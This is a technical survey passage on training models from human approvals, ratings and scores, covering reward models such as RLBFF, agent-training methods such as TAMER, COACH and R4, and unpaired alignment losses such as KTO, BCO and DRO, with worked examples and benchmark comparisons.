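A model with five outputs can judge only those five attributes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, instead make the attribute part of the input. Their model reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", and predicts whether the answer satisfies it. The reward is

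$$r=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no}),$$

so a 90% chance of "yes" gives a reward of 2.2 and a 99% chance gives 4.6. The reward therefore measures how sure the model is that an answer meets the principle, which may differ from how well the answer meets it.

The researchers chose yes-or-no labels because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they expected more disagreement on narrow principles. They derived the labels from annotators' comments on answers in HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset. A language model extracted about 1.2 million principles from the comments, quoting the passage that supported each one. The researchers removed the 14% that an answer only partly satisfied, and kept a principle only if every other annotator of the answer had mentioned something similar. This left about 100,000 principles, with 1,414 distinct names. Three volunteers checked 126 examples,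 and their majority judgment matched the extracted label 89% of the time.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained one version that answers immediately and another that writes out its reasoning first. They tested both versions on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly concern correctness, and on their own PrincipleBench, which covers qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. The scores are percentages.

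| Model | Writes reasoning | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no principles | No | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes-or-no, helpfulness only | No | 79.9 | 71.4 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, similar data | No | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | No | 70.7 | 66.9 | 87.5 |
| Yes-or-no principles | Yes | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM, similar data | Yes | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 |
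| R3-Qwen3-14B | Yes | 84.9 | 60.9 | 67.2 |

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which combined regression on HelpSteer2 attributes with Bradley–Terry training, is the model in this comparison most similar to the HelpSteer2 models. It ranked last among the models that don't write reasoning, but it is also the oldest of them, so its method may not be the cause.

The principle-based model beat the Bradley–Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. But it also received a principle suited to each category of question, which the Bradley–Terry model did not. When it received "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question, its lead fell to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. Much of the original lead therefore came from the category-specific principles. The version trained only on yes-or-no judgements of helpfulness also did slightly better than the Bradley–Terry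 model, which suggests that absolute labels can work at least as well as comparisons on similar data.

Writing out reasoning helped reward models judge correctness but made them worse at judging other qualities. Every reasoning model scored lower on PrincipleBench than every model without reasoning, perhaps because developers train reasoning models mainly on problems with right answers. Reasoning also takes more than 100 times as long. When reasoning models compare two answers, their judgments can depend on which answer comes first. One of them, RewardAnything-8B, was right on JudgeBench 77% of the time when the better answer came first and 65% when it came second. A model that scores each answer separately can't make this error.

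The principles also seem useful for training a policy. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B, its score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5. The Bradley–Terry model generates no reasoning, so the difference could come from the principles, the reasoning or both.

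## Rating the behaviour of agents in control tasks

A language model's answer is complete when someone rates it, so it is clear what the rating refers to. A robot or game character keeps acting while a person rates it, so a score of +1 could refer to its last action, to the whole episode, or to an improvement on what it usually does. A learning algorithm has to assume one of these meanings, and the choice affects what the agent learns.

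Suppose a robot in training rarely gets near a button, and its trainer gives it +4 for pressing the button and +2 for stopping in front of it. Later in training, the robot rolls away from the button, comes back and presses it, and the trainer gives it +1.

| Assumed meaning of the +1 | What the robot learns |
|---|---|
| The last action is worth 1 | The predicted score for pressing falls from 4 towards 1. If it falls below 2, the robot will stop in front of the button instead of pressing it. |
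| The whole episode was good | Rolling away and pressing both become more likely, until other episodes show that rolling away doesn't help. |
| The last action was better than usual | Pressing becomes more likely, and rolling away is unaffected. |

### Predicting the trainer's signal

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat the signal as a label on the last action. Their method, TAMER, trains a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to predict the signal for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted signal:

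$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a').$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning instead maximises the sum of all future rewards, which is risky when a person gives the rewards. If a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the button and nothing for a step away, the agent can collect more reward by stepping back and forth than by pressing the button. Knox and Stone argue that adding up future rewards is also unnecessary, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects.

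When an agent acts several times a second, people can't respond to one action before the next begins. TAMER therefore divides a trainer's signal among recent actions, according to the probability that each one prompted it. In one task the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's response delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

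Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. The agents cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game, compared with 5 for the fastest of four automatic methods that Knox and Stone list. Two of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, agents trained by 19 people beat a standard algorithm for the first five episodes and then roughly matched it.

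These results show that TAMER can learn quickly, but not whether people give an action the same signal throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that the signal changes because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves.

TAMER also depends on the trainer looking ahead. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which going left earns a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. If a trainer reported only the immediate rewards, TAMER would go right and get 10 instead of 14. In the paper's simulations, TAMER did badly with this kind of feedback, although the paper cites evidence that people rarely give it.

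### Praise as a sign of improvement

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the feedback people give on an action depends on how the agent usually behaves. Online participants trained a virtual dog to take the fastest route to a goal without crossing a forbidden area. They responded to each step with a slider from −50 to 50, whose labels included a mild electric shock at the low end and praise and treats at the high end.

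The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes, depending on the group, it crossed the forbidden area, made an unnecessary detour or took the best route. In the third episode every dog made the detour.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean response to the first step of the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden area | +9.8 | +24 |
| Made the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
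| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had behaved badly earlier tended to reward the step, while the others tended to punish it. This is good evidence that feedback depends on the dog's past behaviour. The size of the effect is less certain, because participants had already seen examples of all three kinds of dog, which may have encouraged them to compare dogs.

MacGlashan and colleagues model the signal as an advantage:

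$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 and waiting is worth 4. If the robot presses half the time, its usual behaviour is worth 7 and pressing has an advantage of 3. If it presses 90% of the time, its usual behaviour is worth 9.4 and the advantage of pressing falls to 0.6. A trainer who follows this model will therefore praise the robot less for pressing as it improves.

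The dog experiment only partly fits the model. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but these dogs received an average rating of −18.3. Participants were probably also comparing the detour with the best route.

The researchers' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the signal $f$ directly to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

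where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A positive signal makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Adding the same amount to the signals for every action in a situation doesn't change the average update, much as a prompt offset doesn't change the best policy for a language model.

In tests on a wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. One of the researchers did the training, and COACH could apply a strong reward to a long series of past actions, which TAMER could not. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of treating the signal as an advantage.

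In a further test, the trainer first taught TAMER to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still. When the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted signal for staying below the predicted signal for driving. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

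### Rating whole clips

TAMER and COACH were designed for a person watching the agent as it learns. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask people to rate short recorded clips, and they treat each rating as a judgement of the whole clip. A reward model predicts a reward for every step, and the discounted sum of these is the clip's predicted return, $\hat R(\sigma)$. The method then rescales the returns of all the clips in the batch to run from 0 to 1:

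$$\tilde R(\sigma) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma)-\min \hat R}{\max \hat R-\min \hat R}.$$

Next, it sets boundaries between the rating classes so that each class contains as many clips as the person put in it. Suppose five clips have rescaled returns of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and the person rated two clips bad, two okay and one good. The boundaries go halfway between neighbouring returns, at 0.35 and 0.95. Each class $i$, which runs from $\bar R_i$ to $\bar R_{i+1}$, then gets a number that is positive if the clip's return lies inside the class and negative if it lies outside:

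$$u_i = k\,\big(\tilde R(\sigma)-\bar R_i\big)\big(\bar R_{i+1}-\tilde R(\sigma)\big).$$

The predicted probability that the clip belongs to class $i$ is $e^{u_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{u_j}$ over all the classes.

The loss is the negative log of the probability of the class the person chose. The constant $k$ controls how confident the predictions are. In the example, the clip at 0.5 has a 99% chance of being okay if $k$ is 30, but 38% if $k$ is 1.

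White and colleagues argue that ratings have an advantage over comparisons because a person can rate two clips as both bad. Their method learns which clips are bad relative to the others in the batch, but its rescaling discards information about how good the best clip is in absolute terms.

The researchers tested the method with 20 people, who each trained one of three simulated robots called Cheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. Ratings did about as well as comparisons on Cheetah and better on Swimmer, with seven people training each robot. Hopper learned a backflip with both methods. The researchers preferred the backflip learned from ratings, but they don't report a blind evaluation.

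Participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so each comparison took about 60% longer than a rating. But a comparison involves two clips, so people judged more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating. They found rating less demanding and less frustrating, though on average they liked the two methods equally.

However, participants could rate clips only as good or bad, so the study tested only binary approval against comparisons. The evidence on finer scales comes from smaller tests. One of the researchers rated Cheetah clips using two to eight classes, and the agent learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. With simulated ratings, more classes improved the performance of a walking robot but worsened that of a four-legged one.

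These patterns may depend on other settings, so there is probably no single best number of classes. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) used simulated ratings and found that changing the reward model's activation function raised Cheetah's score with two classes from 130 to almost 300.

Ratings can also guide the policy directly. In *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) add a term to the training objective that pushes the policy away from behaviour in every class except the highest, and most strongly from behaviour in the lowest. They report better results than with the original method. Comparisons alone could not provide this guidance, because the losing clip in a pair may still be good.

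### Fitting ranks

The loss used by White and colleagues pulls every clip towards the middle of its class, even if some good clips are much better than others. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces a method called R4 that avoids this. At each training step, R4 takes one clip from each rating class, predicts their returns and ranks them. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating:

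$$\mathcal L = \frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat{\mathrm{rank}}(\sigma_i)-c_i\big)^2.$$

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks are whole numbers that change in jumps, so they don't indicate which way to adjust the model's rewards. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

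The paper proves that a reward function minimises this loss exactly when it gives every clip in a higher class a greater return than every clip in a lower one. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors and that the reward model can represent the person's true reward function. The soft ranks can be off by up to about 0.39 with five classes. A further analysis suggests that R4 still learns the right order from noisy ratings if better clips get higher ratings on average.

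This guarantees the order of preferences but not their strength. Returns of 1, 2 and 3 for bad, neutral and good clips satisfy it as well as returns of 1, 2 and 100, although the second set would justify much bigger risks.

The researchers compared R4 with the method of White and colleagues and with three comparison-based methods on six simulated tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks and reached a significantly higher final score on four tasks. Each method received the same number of judgements, so the comparison-based methods used twice as many clips.

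This is evidence that R4 learns well from accurate ratings, but not that people should rate instead of comparing. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, so the ratings had none of the inconsistency of human ones. R4 also had its own way of choosing clips and scheduling feedback, although it did about as well without these features on two of the three tasks where the researchers removed them. R4 uses only the order of the classes, so it avoids the uneven scale that probably made exact scores hard to fit in the 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues.

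Eight people also rated clips of a simulated arm, Hopper or both, each choosing how many classes to use, from 4 to 12. With 100 ratings from each person, R4 averaged −27.7 on the arm task, against −44.6 for the method of White and colleagues, and 1,410 against 724 on Hopper. Both differences were statistically significant. Some people put only one clip in a class, and R4 uses every class equally often, so a single mistaken rating could have a large influence. No one in this study made comparisons.

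### Whether finer scales beat good or bad

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) summarises an older view that people usually give poor numerical rewards. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (2023), Yu, Aronson and colleagues tested this view with 90 crowdworkers who watched three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half the workers labelled each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the second 100 clips repeated the first 100.

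The last column below shows how often the two answers would match if people clicked at random, using every option equally often.

| Feedback | Answers that matched | Matches from random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as binary labels if small differences don't matter. This seems reasonable, though a 2-point tolerance would treat a 4 and a 6 as the same. Scores also drifted more between the two sessions, with significant differences for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores, compared with 15 of the 45 who gave binary labels. Scoring took hardly any longer, and both groups averaged about 30 minutes for the whole task.

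STEADY is a method for learning from inconsistent scores by turning each one into a good or bad label with a weight. It starts by splitting a person's first 20 scores into two groups at their average. It then adds each new score to whichever group leaves the two further apart, and swaps extreme scores between the groups if the groups overlap too much. A score gets more weight if it lies beyond its own group's average, on the side away from the other group. A 6 can therefore count as bad from someone who usually gives 8s and 9s, and as good from someone who usually gives 2s and 3s. Like offset-and-slope corrections, STEADY adapts to each person's use of the scale, but it doesn't require an estimate of true quality.

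Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and tested it on the real robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY averaged 4.2 points more than those trained on binary labels. They averaged 5.1 points more than those trained on the raw scores, from which the researchers had subtracted 5 to make low scores negative. Splitting the scores at 5 worked about as badly as using them raw, so a finer scale helped only with the right processing. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers developed and tested STEADY on the same ratings, and the binary labels received no comparable processing.

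Another approach is to help people score consistently. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface that shows four earlier attempts and their scores beside each new one: the two with the closest predicted returns and the two with the most similar movements. People can revise the old scores as their standards change. In a small test, a simulated robot learned to press a button from about 300 human scores. The test had no comparison group that scored attempts without the examples, so it is unclear how much they helped.

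## Training a language model on approvals without pairs

An approval rates one answer without comparing it to another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the second answer in a comparison to cancel the term $\tau\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. A method that trains a policy directly on approvals needs a baseline in place of that second answer.

The right baseline differs between prompts. Suppose an approval gives a reward of 1, a disapproval gives 0, and $\tau$ is 1. Suppose also that people would approve 90% of the reference model's answers to an easy prompt and 10% of its answers to a hard one. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by these factors.

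| Prompt | Approved answers | Disapproved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% approved) | 1.07 | 0.39 |
| Hard (10% approved) | 2.32 | 0.85 |

On the easy prompt, approved answers should stay about as common as before, and disapproved ones should become much rarer. On the hard prompt, approved answers should become much more common. One labelled answer per prompt doesn't directly show whether a prompt is easy or hard.

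### How KTO works

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people decide when outcomes are uncertain. In this theory, people judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point $z_0$. Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments with monetary gambles that the median person values a gain of $g$ dollars at $g^{0.88}$ and an equal loss at $-2.25\,g^{0.88}$. A loss therefore counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size, and each further dollar matters slightly less than the one before.

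KTO replaces the dollars with an implied reward, which is positive if training has made an answer more probable:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the average implied reward of the policy's own answers to the prompt, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model.

In principle, this choice solves the baseline problem. If the current policy is the best one for some reward function $r$, then $r(x,y) = \tau r_\theta(x,y) + \tau\log Z(x)$. Averaging both sides over the policy's answers and subtracting gives

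$$r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y')\big] = \tau\,\big(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0\big).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ has disappeared, and the right-hand side measures how much better an answer is than the policy's usual answer to the same prompt.

The power function in prospect theory made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with a logistic function:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if approved},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if disapproved}.\end{cases}$$

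The loss for an answer is its weight, $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, minus its value. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off, and in practice it limits drift from the reference model much as $\tau$ does. Usually $\beta$ is set to 0.1 and both weights to 1.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require new answers from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of $m$ examples and matches each prompt with the next example's answer, so that the last prompt gets the first answer. It then averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs:

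$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided the correctly matched answers because these are often deliberately good or bad examples, with unusually large implied rewards. The floor is zero because a divergence is never negative.

The shortcut is convenient but loses the cancellation. Every prompt in the batch gets the same reference point, estimated from answers to other prompts, so the reference point can't reflect how hard a particular prompt is.

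### One approved and one disapproved answer

Suppose a batch has two prompts, one with an approved answer and one with a disapproved answer. If the mismatched pairs have implied rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the reference point is 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and both weights at 1, the losses are as follows.

| Answer | Implied reward | Value | Loss | Direction of update | Strength of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
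| Approved | 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | More probable | 0.0248 |
| Disapproved | 6 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Less probable | 0.0235 |

The last column is the size of the loss's slope with respect to the answer's log-probability, $\lambda\beta\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$. The disapproved answer has the larger loss because training has so far made it more probable.

KTO treats the reference point as a constant when computing gradients, so it affects only the strength of an update. The loss always raises the probability of an approved answer and lowers that of a disapproved one. In the example, a reference point of 0 would change the strengths only to 0.0244 and 0.0229. The reference point is therefore a weak baseline. An approved answer to an easy prompt gets about the same update as an equally surprising approved answer to a hard one.

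### Unequal numbers of approvals and disapprovals

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ prevent the more common label from dominating. With $n_D$ approved and $n_U$ disapproved answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \le \frac32.$$

For 1,000 approvals and 10,000 disapprovals, this means setting the disapproval weight $\lambda_U$ to 1 and the approval weight $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. The best ratio of total approval weight to total disapproval weight was 4:3 on a mixture of older preference datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback. The paper suggests giving disapprovals more total weight when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

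These weights balance the two labels across the whole dataset, but not within each prompt. They also can't replace a missing label. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on approved answers alone with a small $\beta$, they got results similar to ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers.

In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested removing approved answers and removing disapproved answers separately. Their model, which refines a whole passage instead of writing from left to right, benefited more from the approved answers. This fits the advice to give approvals slightly more weight.

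### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on the Pythia and Llama models of 2023, which had between 1.4 and 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the answers normally used for fine-tuning. When the models were fine-tuned first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Models trained with DPO without fine-tuning tended to ramble and add made-up turns to the conversation.

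To create an imbalance, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the approved answers at random and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the remaining data still matched or beat one trained with DPO on the full dataset.

The KTO paper also tested the method with only one answer to each prompt. On the OpenAssistant dataset, this reduced the training data for Mistral-7B by 72%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model won 63.1% of its comparisons, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all the answers and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were about 3.6 points, so these results don't clearly separate the methods. With human judges, KTO with all the answers had a higher win rate than DPO (72.9% compared with 62.1%, over 214 comparisons each).

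The next table shows the effect of changing parts of the method. The researchers started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and trained it on UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
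| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| KTO, logarithm of the logistic function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line instead of the logistic function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, approvals given half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, approvals given double weight | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Most of KTO's advantage over DPO disappeared when the researchers took the logarithm of the logistic function, as DPO does. Removing the reference point lowered the score by about 4 points, so the shape of the loss seems to matter more. But these experiments generally used DPO's default learning rate, and the optimal rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times that for DPO, so some of the variants might have done better with their own settings. Most of the changes made little difference on two other benchmarks, which test general knowledge and programming.

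### Approvals made from comparisons

Nearly all these approvals came from comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair, treating the preferred answer as approved and the other as disapproved. They call this a naive assumption, since the preferred answer may be bad or the other one good.

Splitting pairs also removes most of the baseline problem. Every prompt, easy or hard, contributes one approval and one disapproval, so the upward and downward pushes on each prompt roughly balance. The tests with one answer per prompt don't restore the problem, because each label still records whether the answer beat another answer to the same prompt. If the researchers choose at random which answer to keep, easy and hard prompts are equally likely to yield an approval. Discarding approved answers at random makes approvals equally rarer on easy and hard prompts.

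Real approvals would vary with the difficulty of the prompt and with who chooses to click and why. The experiments show that KTO can learn from binary labels that contain the same information as comparisons, but they provide little evidence about how well it learns from users' clicks.

### What the theory establishes

KTO did surprisingly well against DPO, given that it discards the pairing. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer several theoretical explanations, each of which depends on certain conditions.

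Examples that are very hard to learn have almost no effect in KTO training. As an answer's implied reward moves far from the reference point in either direction, its effect on the policy approaches zero, as long as the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an approved answer 30 units below the reference point gets 18% of the maximum gradient weight, and one 60 units below gets 1%.

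This helps if someone approved the improbable answer by mistake. But a correct answer in an unfamiliar style may be just as improbable, and the policy then fails to learn from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and longer training to reduce this underfitting. They expect DPO to do better on preference data with little noise or contradiction, and KTO to do better on noisier data.

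Another result concerns contradictory preferences. Suppose a majority $p$ of people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and the rest prefer $b$. At its optimum, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of $a$ over $b$ by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Answer $b$ remains more probable than $a$ if the reference model favours it strongly enough. With $p$ at 60% and $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 58, so the reference model must make $b$ more than 58 times as probable as $a$. KTO always pushes the odds towards $a$ when $a$ and $b$ are the only possible answers, the two weights are equal, and the reference point stays fixed during each update.

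DPO and KTO both move the odds towards $a$ from where they started. DPO stops at a point that depends on the size of the majority, while KTO keeps pushing with decreasing force. Under the theorem's assumptions, enough training with KTO would leave almost no probability for the answer that 40% of people prefer. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

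Their remaining theorem shows that adding the same offset to every reward for a prompt changes neither the best policy nor the predicted comparisons, but does change the values that KTO's formula assigns if the reference point stays fixed. They suggest this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. The explanation is weak, because if the reference point were the policy's average reward on the prompt, it would rise by the same offset and the values would not change.

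### Other baselines

Later methods compare an answer with something other than KTO's mismatched pairs.

| Method | Baseline for an answer | Can differ between prompts in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Average implied reward of mismatched pairs, or 0 if that is negative | No |
| KTO with a batch mean | Average implied reward of the answers in the batch | No |
| Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) | Midpoint between the averages for approved and disapproved answers | No |
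| Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) | Learned value of the prompt | Yes |
| Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) | Reference model and other answers to the prompt | Yes |
| Policy gradient on fixed data | Learned value of the prompt and the text so far | Yes |

The batch mean is the simplest reference point. Jindal and colleagues use it because their model can only estimate an answer's probability, and using mismatched pairs would require more estimates. They prove that, among baselines shared by a whole batch, the mean minimises the noise that these estimates add to the centred rewards. Their trained model beat the original in 62–66% of comparisons, but they don't report testing the batch mean against KTO's usual reference point.

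BCO treats approvals as a classification problem. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train the policy so that its implied reward predicts the label. The loss is

$$\begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\beta r_\theta-\delta) & \text{if approved},\\ -\log\sigma(\delta-\beta r_\theta) & \text{if disapproved},\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the baseline. They prove that, for an approved and a disapproved answer to the same prompt, the sum of these losses is always greater than the DPO loss. Minimising the BCO loss therefore limits the DPO loss, and a good baseline makes the limit tighter. If $\beta r_\theta$ is 3 for the approved answer and 1 for the disapproved one, the DPO loss is 0.13. The BCO loss is 1.36 with a baseline of 0, but 0.63 with a baseline of 2, the midpoint.

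The logarithm in BCO's loss keeps the push on hard examples strong. When $\beta$ is 0.1, an approved answer 60 units below the baseline gets over 99% of the maximum push, compared with 1% under KTO. This should help when the labels are accurate and hurt when they are wrong.

Jung and colleagues also object to KTO's floor of zero. They argue that the average implied reward should become negative as the policy learns, and that the floor prevents the reference point from following it. The disagreement comes partly from averaging over different answers. The average implied reward can't be negative over the policy's own answers or positive over the reference model's. KTO's reference point is meant to estimate the average over the policy's answers, but it is computed from mismatched answers in the dataset, so the fact that the policy's average can't be negative is not a strong argument for the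 floor.

BCO's baseline is still the same for every prompt. Jung and colleagues therefore tested an additional correction that gives a disapproved answer more weight if its prompt resembles those of approved answers. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, a disapproval would get a weight of 9 on the easy prompt and 1/9 on the hard one. The easy prompt's 10 disapprovals would then count as much as its 90 approvals, and the hard prompt's 90 disapprovals as much as its 10 approvals. To estimate the weights, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether people would approve the answer.

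DRO learns a separate baseline for each prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train the policy together with a second network, $V$, by minimising

$$\frac12\big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\,r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2.$$

DRO's loss is zero only for the best policy together with $V(x)=\tau\log Z(x)$, provided that the data can contain exactly the answers that the reference model can produce. DRO can use scores as well as approvals, and it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. In practice, the value network has to generalise from similar prompts.

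In the earlier example, the correct values are 0.93 for the easy prompt and 0.16 for the hard one, so approved answers should have implied rewards of 0.07 and 0.84 respectively. Unlike KTO, DRO lowers the probability of an approved answer if its implied reward is above this target. A single baseline of 0.55 for both prompts would set impossible targets, because the probabilities of the answers would add up to 147% for the easy prompt and 68% for the hard one.

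An error in the baseline does less harm when the policy generates its own training answers, because the error then affects the noise in the updates but not their average. DRO learns from a fixed dataset that another model may have produced, so an error in the baseline changes what the policy learns.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) introduces NCA, which compares answers with the reference model as well as with one another. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) lists its loss for a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$, which is

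$$-\log\sigma(\beta r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_l).$$

The sum of the terms for the preferred answer is smallest when $\beta r_w$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so NCA's loss discourages a fall in that answer's probability. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can reduce the probability of both. But NCA needs several answers to each prompt, as Jung and colleagues point out, so it can't learn from isolated approvals.

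The last alternative applies a policy gradient to rewards of +1 for approved answers and −1 for disapproved ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm traditionally used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained the policy on a fixed dataset and used a small network to predict the value to subtract from the rewards. The method matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, but it was sensitive to its settings.

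### Which method does best

None of these methods is consistently best, and few comparisons tune them equally well. The fairest comparison is probably *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), which tried a range of $\beta$ values for every method. In its experiments training Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, KTO and NCA clearly beat DPO and gave answers of a more reasonable length.

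Results were mixed for a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback. DPO did better than KTO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, scoring 18.4 and 19.8 on its two measures against KTO's 17.4 and 14.6. On MT-Bench, KTO scored 5.98 and NCA 6.03, while DPO scored 5.52. DPO led on tests of science questions and truthfulness but lagged on following precise instructions. These differences may partly reflect the choice of learning rate, which Ethayarajh and colleagues say matters more than $\beta$.

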